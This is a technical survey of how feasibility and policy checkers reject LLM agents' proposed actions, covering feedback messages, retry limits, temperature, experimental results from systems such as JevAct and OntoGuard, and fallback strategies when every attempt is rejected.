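
### One rejection in ALFWorld

Suppose the agent in the bathroom task has just cleaned the cloth and, while still at the sink, tries to put it in the bathtub basin. This breaks one of the rules that Wen and colleagues learned, that "put" fails if the agent is not at the target location. The checker's message in this table is an illustrative example in the format their rules produce. The last column follows their algorithm, which saves only executed actions and the replies to them.

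| Stage | Text | Kept in the history? |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply from ALFWorld | You clean the cloth 1 using the sinkbasin 1. | Yes |
| First proposal | put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1 | No |
| Checker's message | You are at sinkbasin 1, so you cannot put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1. Go to bathtubbasin 1 first. | No |
| Second proposal, which the checker accepts | go to bathtubbasin 1 | Yes |
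| ALFWorld's reply | You arrive at bathtubbasin 1. On the bathtubbasin 1, you see nothing. | Yes |

The "put" command was right but came one step too early. The agent can propose it again at the next step, and the checker will accept it.

### What the message can contain

The simplest rejection message gives only the verdict, like the "illegal action" warning in Lou and colleagues' AutoHarness. Their legality function returns only True or False, so the message can't include a reason for the rejection. A trained model that outputs only a score has the same limitation.

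Liu and colleagues build the message from the rule the action violates. In their greenhouse example, the message can be that no seed exists. Wen and colleagues add a suggested correction. For the cloth, the three kinds of message might be "Illegal action", "You are not at bathtubbasin 1" and "You are not at bathtubbasin 1. Go there first."

A correction saves the model from working out how to meet the condition, but it can be wrong, as with the WALL-E 2.0 rule whose suggestion was to put food in the microwave before heating it. It can also be too specific. An agent with a full hand could put the object down in many places, and the best one depends on the task, which a feasibility rule doesn't include. In that case it is safer to state the condition and leave the choice to the model.

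*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a program that checks customer-service agents' actions against company policy. Its rejection messages can include calculated values. In one example, an airline passenger with two bags may check three for free, but the agent tries to charge for one. The message gives the correct number of paid bags, 0, next to the agent's 1. JevAct also tells the agent that it may correct the call, ask the user for missing information or explain why it can't fulfil the request. If the agent judges its call to be correct already, it may resubmit it, which lets it contest a false rejection.

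### Precondition errors as prompts

*Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of re-prompting a model with error messages. It used VirtualHome, a household simulator with 22 kinds of action, and a GPT-3 model that wrote a plan one step at a time. When a step failed, a program added the error to the plan so far, followed by the words "A correct step would be to", and the model completed the sentence. For example, after the error "I don't have the food", the model's next step was to walk to the groceries.

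An earlier comparison, which Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2024) repeated in *CAPE*, tested three messages for telling the agent that its action had failed: "Task Failed", "I cannot" followed by the action and object, and the same sentence with the cause added. Another version sent no message and tried candidate actions in ranked order until one would execute. *CAPE* ran the comparison on 100 VirtualHome tasks and on a physical robot, and also tested a version whose prompt included three examples of errors and their corrections.

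In this table, "correct" is the share of plans that human judges considered successful, counting only the part of each plan that could run. "Tries" is the average number of corrections per plan.

| Response to a failed step | VirtualHome, 2022: correct (tries) | VirtualHome, *CAPE*: correct (tries) | Robot, *CAPE*: correct (tries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 38.2% | 16.7% |
| Next candidate, no message | 28.7% (4.1) | 38.9% (7.7) | 13.3% (13.2) |
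| "Task Failed" | 30.1% (0.5) | 41.1% (1.1) | 18.3% (2.3) |
| Failed action named | 30.4% (0.5) | 42.2% (0.9) | 20.0% (1.8) |
| Cause stated | 41.8% (0.3) | 42.6% (0.7) | 31.7% (1.9) |
| Cause stated, with examples | Not tested | 47.0% (0.9) | 45.0% (2.9) |

In *CAPE*'s VirtualHome tests, about 98% of plans were fully executable whether the error message gave the full cause or only said "Task Failed", compared with 76% when the program tried other candidates without a message. The cause made more difference on the robot, where it raised the share of executable plans from 75% to 100%.

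It is less clear how much the cause helps the model choose a useful action. Giving the cause instead of "Task Failed" raised the share of correct plans by 12 points in the 2022 experiment but by only 1.5 points in the larger VirtualHome test. The 13-point gain on the robot comes from just six tasks in two scenes each.

Making every step executable doesn't necessarily improve the plan. In the 2022 experiment, moving down the list of candidates reduced the share of correct plans from 36% to 29%. *CAPE* also tested SayCan, a method that scores each action by how likely the language model is to choose it and whether it can run now. With perfect information about feasibility, every SayCan plan in VirtualHome was executable, but the judges considered only 29% correct. Raman and colleagues observed that, on the robot, the executable actions the model rated most likely often did nothing to remove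 the obstacle, while the ones that would have removed it scored too low. Unlike a filter, an error message can make the model more likely to choose those actions.

In VirtualHome the simulator reported the errors, so every rejection was justified. A learned checker sometimes gives a false reason, and a detailed false reason could mislead the agent more than a bare warning. The GPT-3 model is also far weaker than current models, which may need less explanation.

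### The effect of a second attempt

A rejection makes the model try again, which might help even if the rejection is arbitrary. *Think Before You Act* tested this with a control that rejected every write call once without checking it. A write call is one that changes something, such as booking or cancelling a flight. In a single run of 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 50% on its own, 50% with the control and 72% with JevAct.

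A second test used three runs per task and measured the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three:

| Agent | No checks | Every write sent back once | JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 28% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 42% | 42% |

For gpt-oss-120b, random rejections at JevAct's usual rate worked as well as JevAct's own. The model seems to have benefited from reconsidering its actions, whether or not they were wrong. An experiment on a feasibility checker should therefore include random rejections as a control, because a gain that appears to come from the rules may come from the extra attempt.

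This test doesn't show which message works best, because the control also rejected correct calls. It therefore differed from JevAct both in which actions it rejected and in what the agent read afterwards. A direct test would reject the same actions each time and vary only the message, as Raman and colleagues did with the older model.

Asking the model to review its own work is not a reliable substitute for a checker. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, plans got worse when language models critiqued them and better when a sound external program checked them. That research includes *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024).

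Their own experiments used tasks with hidden formal rules, where a single infeasible action ended the run. The best agent completed only 40% of the solvable tasks, and most failed runs ended with an infeasible action. Adding a critic or a memory of the agent's reflections did not improve on plain ReAct. The agents also changed the state far more often than they inspected it, so they often lacked the facts needed for a good self-review.

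### Repeated proposals and temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how much its choices vary. If an option has probability p_i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

As the temperature T approaches 0, the most likely option takes all the probability. The model then gives the same answer to the same prompt, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware. *Think Before You Act* and Wen and colleagues both ran their agents at temperature 0. If their checkers had rejected an action without adding feedback to change the prompt, the model would probably have proposed the same action until the attempt limit.

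Two other ways to get a different answer are to raise the temperature and to exclude actions that the checker has already rejected. Suppose that at the sink the model gives a 90% probability to putting the cloth in the bathtub basin, 8% to going there first, and 2% to going to drawer 1, which is feasible but unhelpful. Treating each action as a single choice, the probabilities for the next attempt would be:

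| Method, without feedback | Put the cloth in the basin | Go to the basin | Go to drawer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Temperature 1, rejected action excluded | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 0, rejected action excluded | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, five more attempts have a 59% chance of all repeating the rejected command. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this to 16%, but the chance that a new proposal is the useful action also falls, from 80% to 67%. Excluding the rejected command avoids both problems here, but only because the useful action was already the model's second choice. Feedback can help even when the useful action initially ranks much lower, because it gives the model new information.

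Of these tests, the version without messages in Raman and colleagues' experiments comes closest to excluding rejected actions, since it never tried the same candidate twice in a row. In VirtualHome, it needed at least seven times as many tries as any version with messages. However, its candidates all came from the model's original response. A model that received a list of rejected actions and wrote a new proposal might do better.

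Such a list is easy to add to the feedback, and a program can check each new proposal against it to catch exact repeats. The list must be cleared after every executed action, because once the agent reaches the bathtub basin, it should use the rejected "put" command, and a permanent ban would prevent it from finishing the task. Exclusion also makes a false rejection harder to recover from, because the agent can't propose the right action again in the same state.

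A sensible order is to start with specific feedback at temperature 0, add the list if the model repeats itself, and raise the temperature only for later retries. This keeps the agent's ordinary steps predictable. The order is based on the reasoning above, since neither Wen and colleagues nor *Think Before You Act* varied the temperature.

### How long to keep the feedback

JevAct adds its feedback to the prompt for one call, then deletes both the feedback and the rejected proposal. OntoGuard, by Liu and colleagues, does much the same. It makes a temporary copy of the history, adds the feedback, and asks the model for another action. If the checker rejects that action too, OntoGuard starts again from the original history and adds only the new feedback.

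Deleting each message so quickly can make the agent alternate between the same rejected actions. Suppose the agent is at the countertop, holding cloth 1, and proposes taking cloth 2. The checker replies that the agent's hand is full, so the agent proposes putting cloth 1 in the bathtub basin. The checker then replies that the agent is in the wrong place. The prompt no longer includes the message about the full hand, so the model may propose taking cloth 2 again. At temperature 0, the same two prompts would keep producing the same two actions. Keeping every message until the agent executes an action would prevent this and add a few lines to the prompt.

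There are better reasons to delete feedback once the step is over. "You are not at bathtubbasin 1" stops being true as soon as the agent goes there. If the checker wrongly rejects an action because it missed a plate on the countertop, a permanent message that there is no plate could mislead the agent for the rest of the task. Long histories of criticism may also distract the model. *Think Before You Act* gives this as its reason for deleting feedback but does not test keeping it.

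The drawback is that the agent has no record of the mistake. If it tries to open a drawer from across the room, receives a correction and succeeds, its history shows only that it walked to the drawer and opened it. It may make the same mistake at the next drawer. The checker will catch it again, so the mistake takes an extra model call rather than a step in the environment. With six drawers, the agent could make six extra calls, none of which would count toward the invalid action rate.

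One solution is to keep the general rule and delete the message about the particular case. Wen and colleagues tried a version of this on 50 ALFWorld tasks by putting their rules in the agent's prompt as well as in the checker. The environment refused 4.7% of actions, down from 11.0% with the checker alone, but the agent completed 46 tasks instead of 47. That one-task difference could easily be chance, so the test shows no clear effect on success. Adding a rule to the prompt only after the agent has broken it twice would keep the prompt shorter.

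Feedback that stays in the history needs a label, because other parts of the system may read it. Wen and colleagues give the agent's own model a second prompt, asking it to judge whether the agent has finished each stage of its plan. In the WebShop version, they tell the model not to count observations that begin with "[Rule_" as evidence of progress. Without that instruction, the model might mistake a checker's message about a button for a reply from the shop.

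### Checking every action or only some

JevAct doesn't check everything the agent does. Its loop has four stages:

1. **Propose.** The model writes a message to the user, a tool call or both.
2. **Trigger.** A write call or a hand-off triggers a check. A hand-off is when the agent transfers the user to a person or tells the user that nothing more can be done. Everything else goes ahead immediately.
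3. **Check.** For a write call, code first compares the request with the records. A separate model, Kev-27B, then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed a cancellation. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.
4. **Commit or revise.** If the proposal passes, JevAct executes it. Otherwise, the agent revises it using the feedback, at most twice for a write call and once for a hand-off.

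The hand-off check looks for troubleshooting steps that the agent has skipped. For example, a phone may have no mobile data because the user is abroad and roaming is off. If the agent hasn't asked whether the user is travelling, JevAct sends it back to ask. In the airline tests, *Think Before You Act* switched this check off because it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in otherwise successful runs.

JevAct concentrates on writes and hand-offs because mistakes there are hard to undo. This reason applies less to feasibility checks, since an action the environment refuses normally changes nothing. If the check is a few lines of Python, it can run on every action with very little computation. The rules themselves also limit what gets checked. Wen and colleagues' location rules, for example, apply only to "put", "open" and "take".

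Checking only some actions makes more sense when a check is slow or often wrong. Kev-27B reads the policy, the conversation and earlier tool results before each write, and in the airline tests 41% of these inputs were longer than 8,192 tokens. Each check also adds another chance of a false rejection. If mistakes are independent, checking three feasible actions instead of 15 at OntoGuard's false rejection rate would lower the chance of at least one false rejection from 92% to 40%.

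Logs of past refusals can help identify which actions are worth checking. If the environment almost never refuses a type of command, checking it can prevent few errors and may block a valid action. The choice also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' benchmark, one infeasible action ends the run, so every action that changes the state is worth checking, but actions that only inspect it are not. A WebShop purchase ends the task, so it is also worth a slower check that the product is right.

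JevAct also checks for errors that have already happened. In a test of tool use without a written policy, it looks for error messages containing words such as "must" or "needs to". If the agent is about to end its turn without resolving one, Kev-27B picks the tool that would meet the requirement, and the agent receives feedback to use it. A text agent could recover from a false acceptance in the same way if the environment's error messages included the reason an action failed. ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens.", so the reason would have to come from the checker's own rules.

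## Choosing how many attempts to allow

A retry loop needs an attempt limit because an agent may never produce an action that the checker accepts. A higher limit gives the agent more chances to find one, but each additional attempt requires another model call and adds to the risk that an imperfect checker accepts an infeasible action.

### Limits in current systems

Published limits differ both in size and in what they count:

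| System | Limit | Applies to | Most proposals checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 5 re-samples | Each action | 6 |
| JevAct, write calls | 2 re-samples | Each write call | 2 |
| JevAct, hand-offs | 1 re-sample | Each hand-off | 1 |
| OntoGuard | Not specified | Each action | Not specified |
| WALL-E | About 50 replanning rounds | Each Minecraft task | Not specified |

With K re-samples, the number of candidates checked, n, is K + 1 if the system checks the last re-sample and K if it executes that one unchecked. Wen and colleagues describe five re-samples after the original proposal, so their checker can examine six candidates. Their pseudocode differs slightly, because it requests another action after the sixth rejection, and this seventh proposal would run unchecked. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, allows two re-samples for a write call but checks only the first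 two proposals and executes the third.

OntoGuard has an iteration limit, but Liu and colleagues don't specify its value. The K = 5 in their paper is the length of the window they use to learn ordering rules, not the iteration limit.

In WALL-E, Zhou and colleagues limit how often the agent can revise its plan during a whole task. Their results put the limit at roughly 45 to 50 rounds. They count every failed task as having used the maximum number of rounds, and one version of WALL-E failed 57% of the tasks in the hardest group and averaged 28.41 rounds, so the maximum can't be much above 28.41/0.57, or about 50. Another agent averaged 45.29 rounds on a different group, so the maximum can't be below 45.29.

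A limit per task lets the agent use many attempts on one difficult step, but it may then have none left for later steps. A limit per action avoids this but allows a large total. With K = 5 and a cap of 50 steps, one ALFWorld task could use 250 re-samples. *LATTS* (2025), a method that checks each step of a model's written reasoning, limits both the number of candidates per step and the number of fallbacks. Without the second limit, it could loop forever, because some fallbacks return to an earlier step.

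None of these papers tests different limits on the number of attempts a feasibility checker allows. The closest is a test of JevAct's policy checks on 50 airline tasks, in which GPT-4.1 completed 72% when allowed two revisions and 68% when allowed one. The difference is two tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. JevAct also rejected only about 19 proposals in total with two revisions and 16 with one, so the second revision had few chances to help. Li and colleagues also varied a limit, but for their WebShop purchase check, which doesn't test feasibility.

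### How much more attempts can help

A simple model shows what a higher limit can and can't achieve. As before, p is the share of proposals that are feasible, and t and f are the chances that the checker accepts a feasible and an infeasible one. The chance that it accepts any given proposal is

s = tp + f(1 − p).

If the proposals are independent, the checker rejects all n of them with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance that it accepts one is therefore

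1 − (1 − s)^n.

The loop stops at the first accepted proposal. For that to be a feasible action on attempt j, the checker must reject j − 1 proposals and then accept a feasible one, which has probability (1 − s)^(j−1) × tp. Adding this up for attempts 1 to n gives the chance that the loop ends with a feasible action:

(tp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the same formula for systems that generate several complete answers and submit one at random from those a verifier accepts. Choosing the first accepted answer gives the same result because the order of independent answers doesn't matter.

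As n grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches tp/s, the share of accepted actions that are feasible. More attempts can't raise this ceiling, because an action accepted on the sixth attempt is as likely to be infeasible as one accepted on the first.

Wen and colleagues' ALFWorld results give realistic values for p and f. Without the checker, the environment refused 26.33% of their agent's actions, so p is about 0.737. With the checker, it refused 11.81%. If the checker never blocked a feasible action (t = 1) and every remaining refusal was a false acceptance, f was about 0.375. This estimate is rough because the fallback may have executed some rejected actions that the environment then refused, and because the checker also changes which states the agent reaches.

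The table compares this checker with a stricter one that has the error rates (t = 0.845 and f = 0.013) from OntoGuard's accuracy test. Both use p = 0.737, although OntoGuard's rates come from ScienceWorld.

| Candidates checked | Permissive checker: any accepted | Permissive checker: feasible one accepted | Strict checker: any accepted | Strict checker: feasible one accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
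| 1 | 83.6% | 73.7% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 87.8% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The permissive checker almost always accepts one of the first three candidates, but about 12% of the actions it accepts are infeasible. Checking six candidates instead of three raises the chance of ending with a feasible action by only 0.4 percentage points. Beyond three attempts, improving the rules would help far more. Halving f, the share of infeasible candidates that the checker accepts, would raise the upper limit on that chance from 88.2% to 93.7%.

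The strict checker needs more attempts because it blocks more feasible actions, but it accepts hardly any infeasible ones. In practice, retries would repair its mistakes less well than the table suggests, because a rule that wrongly blocks "take plate 1 from countertop 1" will block it every time. The agent may then find another feasible action, but that action may not help with the task.

### When some states are harder than others

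The formula assumes that every state has the same p. Suppose instead that 95% of proposals are feasible in nine out of ten states, but only 10% are feasible in the rest. The average p is 0.865. With a perfect checker and that average in every state, the agent would fail to find an acceptable action within six candidates in only 0.135^6 of steps, or about 0.0006%. With unequal states, the figure is

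0.9 × 0.05^6 + 0.1 × 0.9^6 ≈ 5.3%.

Almost all of these failures come from the hard states. Getting the failure rate below 1% would take 22 candidates, compared with three if all states were equally hard.

| Candidate | Steps that reach it | Chance of acceptance once reached | Share of all steps resolved here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 38.3% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 1.0% |
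| 4 | 7.3% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 10.0% | 0.6% |

The chance of acceptance falls with each attempt because actions in easy states are usually accepted early. After one rejection, the chance that the agent is in a hard state is two-thirds, and after two it is 97%. If all states were equally hard, the third column would stay at 86.5%, so developers can detect this problem from a log of acceptances by attempt number, without labelling states as easy or hard.

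With an imperfect checker, later acceptances are also less trustworthy. If the checker in this example had f = 0.375, about 6% of the actions it accepted on the first attempt would be infeasible, rising to 38% on the second and 73% on the third. The share rises even though the checker is no less accurate, because by the third attempt most proposals come from hard states, where nine in ten are infeasible.

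### Evidence from whole answers

Iyengar found similarly unequal difficulty in 128 competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, was correct in 27% of its attempts on average. With ten attempts at each problem, it would have solved 96% of them at least once if they had all been equally hard. Its measured success rates on the individual problems put this figure at only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

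Very different systems can fail at the same tasks. Iyengar examined the results of 175 agent systems on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, and found 26 issues that none of them solved. Switching to another model after a few failures may therefore help less than that model's average success rate suggests.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports a more extreme split in outcomes when coding agents' tool calls failed. The software repeated certain calls up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. All the temporary faults that triggered a retry cleared. In 101 other runs, both retries failed and no later operation on the environment succeeded. These retries repeated the same call rather than asking for a new action, but they show that a few retries can be enough for some failures while no number of retries would fix others.

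In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how false acceptances affect the best number of attempts. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They submitted the first program that passed the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. A correct submission earned one point, a faulty one incurred a penalty, and finding no passing program scored zero.

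With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation deducted nothing for extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The share of wrong answers among those accepted grew with the number of attempts because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving harder ones on which faulty programs were more likely to pass.

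This result holds only if tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the same p, t and f, each extra attempt would add correct and incorrect acceptances in the same ratio. The best limit would then be either zero attempts or as many as possible, depending on the penalty.

The result also varied between models. Wrong acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so the best limit for those models was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, but it supports measuring the limit for each model rather than adopting five as a general rule.

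Iyengar also shows that the right limit depends on how strict the checker is. On SWE-Bench Verified, submitting a single random attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. Filtering that attempt through a model-based verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier blocked some correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses these settings using a labelled pilot, therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

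Running more checks on the same answer doesn't necessarily help either. On another set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. If a judge accepts a wrong answer, asking it again or asking a second judge may well produce the same mistake. Repeating a check written as ordinary code is pointless because the same action and state record always produce the same verdict.

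### What applies to single actions

The ceiling applies to any loop that stops at the first accepted proposal, and difficulty is likely to vary wherever some situations confuse an agent more than others. The numerical limits from these studies don't transfer directly.

A wrong final answer counts as a failure, while an infeasible action in ALFWorld usually wastes one step. The four-point penalty in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment would be far too high for most ALFWorld actions, but it might be too low where one infeasible action ends the run.

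The studies also drew their answers independently, without telling the model why earlier ones had failed. A retry loop with feedback can change p after each rejection. If the checker's message tells the agent to go to the sink first, a proposal that had a 10% chance of being feasible might become almost certain to be feasible. If the message is misleading, p could fall. When the chance of acceptance changes from attempt to attempt, the general formula is

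1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_n),

where s_j is the chance that the checker accepts proposal j after rejecting all the earlier ones.

At temperature 0, which Wen and colleagues used, re-samples differ mainly because of the checker's feedback, so they aren't independent draws.

Hard states also have different causes from hard mathematics problems. A model may lack the ability to solve a mathematics problem, but in a text environment some action is almost always feasible. An ALFWorld agent can walk to another location, and a TextCraft agent can look at its inventory. If 90% of an agent's proposals are infeasible, it probably has a mistaken belief about the state or keeps trying to skip a step. A better rejection message could correct this, while another attempt with the same message may not.

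### Setting the limit from a log

A developer can choose the limit by comparing the benefit of each extra attempt with its cost:

1. **Run a pilot with a generous limit.** Let the agent try up to ten candidates in each state, using the same feedback and temperature as the final system. A log from a system with K = 2 can't show what a fourth candidate would have achieved.
2. **Record results by attempt number.** For each attempt j, count how many steps reached it, how many proposals the checker accepted, and how many of those the environment executed. Let g_j be the number executed divided by the number of steps that reached attempt j. It excludes false acceptances, which would otherwise make late attempts look more useful than they are.
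3. **Price an attempt.** Include the model call, the check and the delay. A short Python rule adds almost nothing to the cost of the call. JevAct's judge, Kev-27B, took 2.72 seconds per request on a GPU handling four requests at once, so two checks could add more than five seconds.
4. **Price the alternative.** Estimate how much better it is to get a feasible action from another attempt than to use the fallback immediately. If the fallback only wastes a step, this value, v, may be little more than the cost of one extra model call. If the fallback could end the run, v may be close to the value of completing the task.
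5. **Stop where the gain falls below the cost.** Another attempt is worthwhile while v × g_j is greater than its cost, c. If false acceptances do more harm than the fallback, subtract the expected extra harm from v × g_j first.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and avoiding the fallback is worth 18 cents. With the acceptance rates in the unequal-difficulty example, the second candidate is worth 38.3% of 18 cents, or 6.9 cents. The third is worth 2.2 cents and the fourth 1.8 cents, which is less than it costs, so the loop should check three candidates (K = 2). If avoiding the fallback were worth only 4 cents, even the second candidate would be worth less than it costs, and the system should use the fallback after the first rejection.

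This calculation uses the chance that an attempt succeeds once the agent reaches it, not the share of all steps resolved there. The third candidate resolves only 1% of all steps, but the agent needs it in only 8.3% of them, so its chance of success is about 12%.

Estimating how often later attempts succeed requires a large log. In the same example, 1,000 steps would produce 135 second attempts but only 73 fourth attempts, of which about seven would succeed. Combining all attempts from the fourth onwards gives a steadier estimate. Separating the log by action type can also help, because an agent may correct a wrong location on its second try but repeatedly misread a recipe. A limit based on a single average could then be too low for one type of mistake and too high for another.

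### Stopping before the limit

The retry loop should end early if the agent starts repeating itself. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) reports that agents built on diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them one by one, often repeated one action or alternated between two. Lower temperatures led to more repetition in 21 of 24 comparisons. These agents were repeating executed actions rather than rejected proposals, but a retry loop at temperature 0 is also prone to repetition.

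Comparing each proposal with the full list of actions rejected in the current state catches both patterns. If the agent still repeats a rejected action after the program shows it that list or raises the temperature once, the program should go straight to the fallback.

Preventing repetition doesn't guarantee a useful action. In one ALFWorld setting, a method that reduced repetition also completed fewer tasks. A repeated proposal may also be correct, in which case the rejection is an error that more attempts won't fix. Repeats that follow a clear rejection message are therefore worth saving for review.

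A separate limit on re-samples for the whole task protects against a faulty rule that blocks nearly everything. It can also let the agent use attempts saved on easy steps for harder ones. Iyengar simulated a similar approach on programming problems by stopping work on each problem after the first accepted answer and giving the unused budget to unsolved problems. This raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan with the same total budget. The gain was small because most of the remaining problems could not be solved by any model tested.

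## What to do when every attempt is rejected

When the last permitted proposal fails the check, the system can run a rejected action anyway, request another proposal and run it unchecked, or end the task. Other options include showing the agent a list of legal actions, looking around, making a new plan or asking a person.

### What published systems do at the limit

Papers tend to describe the fallback in only one sentence, and their pseudocode sometimes differs from that description. Wen and colleagues write that the system runs the last sampled action, which the checker has just rejected. Their pseudocode instead runs a newer proposal that the checker never examined.

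The fallback in the pseudocode is probably better. If proposals are independent and the checker accepts feasible actions more often than infeasible ones, a new proposal is more likely to be feasible than a rejected one.

JevAct, the policy checker in *Think Before You Act*, eventually runs a proposal without checking it, so that it can't block the agent forever. For write calls, the second rejection message tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again. If the agent calls the tool again anyway, JevAct runs the call. If both rejections were wrong, the agent has to ignore the message to get the correct call executed.

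*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BlackSwan, a system that checks actions that change data in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps. BlackSwan lists specific ways a proposed action could be wrong and looks for evidence of each. According to the abstract, the action runs only if none of these suspicions survives testing. But in the appendix's algorithm, after three redrafts, the fourth version runs even if the evidence has confirmed that something is wrong with it.

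Liu and colleagues end the task instead. In simplified form, OntoGuard's loop is:

```
k = 0; valid = False
while k < K and not valid:
    if checker accepts action:
        valid = True
    else:
        action = new proposal
        k = k + 1
if valid: execute action
else: return Failure
```

After the last rejection, the model writes another proposal, but the loop ends before the checker examines it. With K = 5, the checker examines five proposals and the system discards a sixth unchecked. With K = 1, the only replacement is never checked, so retrying can't help. Checking the final proposal before ending the loop would fix this with only one extra check.

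Liu and colleagues argue that blocking a valid action only adds a replanning step. In their pseudocode, this is true only while attempts remain. When they run out, "return Failure" ends the whole task. The agent may rarely have reached this limit in their experiments. On one genetics task, OntoGuard completed 90% of runs, and the expert takes about 130 steps. If the agent's runs were about as long, at most about one step in 1,200 can have ended the task this way.

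| System | Proposals checked | What happens after the last rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, text | 6 | The sixth proposal runs despite its rejection |
| Wen and colleagues, pseudocode | 6 | A seventh proposal runs unchecked |
| JevAct, write calls | 2 | A third proposal runs unchecked |
| BlackSwan | 4 | The fourth proposal runs despite its rejection |
| OntoGuard | K | The system discards one more proposal and ends the task |

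### Deadlock

Suppose a faulty TextCraft rule doesn't count oak planks as planks, so it blocks "craft 4 stick using 2 oak planks". If the task needs sticks and oak planks are the only planks the agent can get, the agent can't finish without this command.

Because the rule is ordinary code, raising the attempt limit from 5 to 50 would add 45 model calls without making the command any more likely to pass.

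If the agent is still proposing the craft command when it reaches the limit, running that last proposal makes the sticks and lets the task continue. Ending the task instead makes the agent fail every task that depends on this command. It also hides the fault, because the command never reaches the environment, where its success would show that the rule was wrong.

The fallback may never start if the agent alternates between a rejected action and an accepted one. After the first rejection of the craft command, the agent could propose "inventory", which the checker accepts, and then repeat both proposals at the next step. Wen and colleagues' design saves only executed actions, so the agent's history would not show the rejections. The agent could use all 40 steps this way without reaching the attempt limit. Its invalid action rate would be 0%, because the environment would have refused nothing.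 To catch this, the system has to count how often a rule rejects the same action over the whole run.

A false rejection causes deadlock only if every route to the goal needs the blocked action. In the circuit task where OntoGuard probably blocked valid wirings, the agent could still have used the wiring from the demonstrations.

In chess, a player in check may have only one legal move, and that move can be an en passant capture, in which a pawn takes another pawn that has just advanced two squares. A checker that omits this rule would reject the only legal move. Lou and colleagues give no attempt limit for AutoHarness's checker, so in such a position the loop they describe would continue indefinitely.

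### Fallbacks that try something else

If the checker rejects every proposal, a system could switch to AutoHarness's filter form, in which code generates legal moves and the language model ranks them. Lou and colleagues report no results for this form, although the code that generates the moves made no illegal ones in their tests. In WebShop, the state record already contains the clickable items, so the system could show them to the agent.

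The list of legal actions may have the same gap as the checker. If both come from code that omits en passant, the list will be empty in the chess example. A legal action may also be useless. Raman and colleagues found that SayCan's plans were always executable but mostly wrong.

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model supplies several candidate movements at once. A program runs the highest-ranked one that the robot can perform and returns the reasons for rejection only if none passes. The paper also compares rejecting an unreachable position with moving the robot as close to it as possible. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten tasks with rejection and all ten with approximation, but approximation required an average of 46.9 planning decisions, compared with 16.7 for rejection. The success rates differ by only one task, which was run once under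 each condition. Few text commands have an obvious approximation, although a program could correct a misspelled object name.

When every attempt is rejected, the system can take an observing action, which can repair a gap in the state record. If the code missed the sentence reporting that the agent had collected planks, "inventory" would restore the correct count and the craft command would pass. Observing wouldn't help with the faulty recipe rule, since the record was already right. If the same rejection recurs after one observation, the system should try another fallback.

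The checker must allow actions that only gather information. In a customer service example from *The Verifier Tax* (2026), an agent must confirm a user's identity before changing an order. The verifier is prompted to always approve searches for a user's ID, because rejecting them for lack of a verified ID would block the only way to get one. BlackSwan also gathers evidence through read-only calls, up to 50 per check, and its software blocks any call that would change data. In most text environments, though, looking around uses up a step.

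**Making a new plan** helps when the agent's plan depends on an impossible action and another route exists. *TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The system combines several plans, picks a path with a solver and replans when an action's result differs from the prediction. GPT-4.1-mini solved 46% of puzzles with replanning and 38% without it. That difference could be chance, because each figure has an uncertainty of about five points. In a simpler version without the solver or strict adherence to the plan, replanning raised success from 11% to 37%. Unexpected results triggered the new plans here, so the experiment doesn't show how well replanning works after repeated rejections.

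*Affordance Agent Harness* (2026) describes an image-analysis system that normally chooses its next step with a scoring formula, but has a language model choose if the same problem persists for two consecutive retries. A text agent could likewise switch to replanning when two proposals in a row break the same rule, even if it has attempts left.

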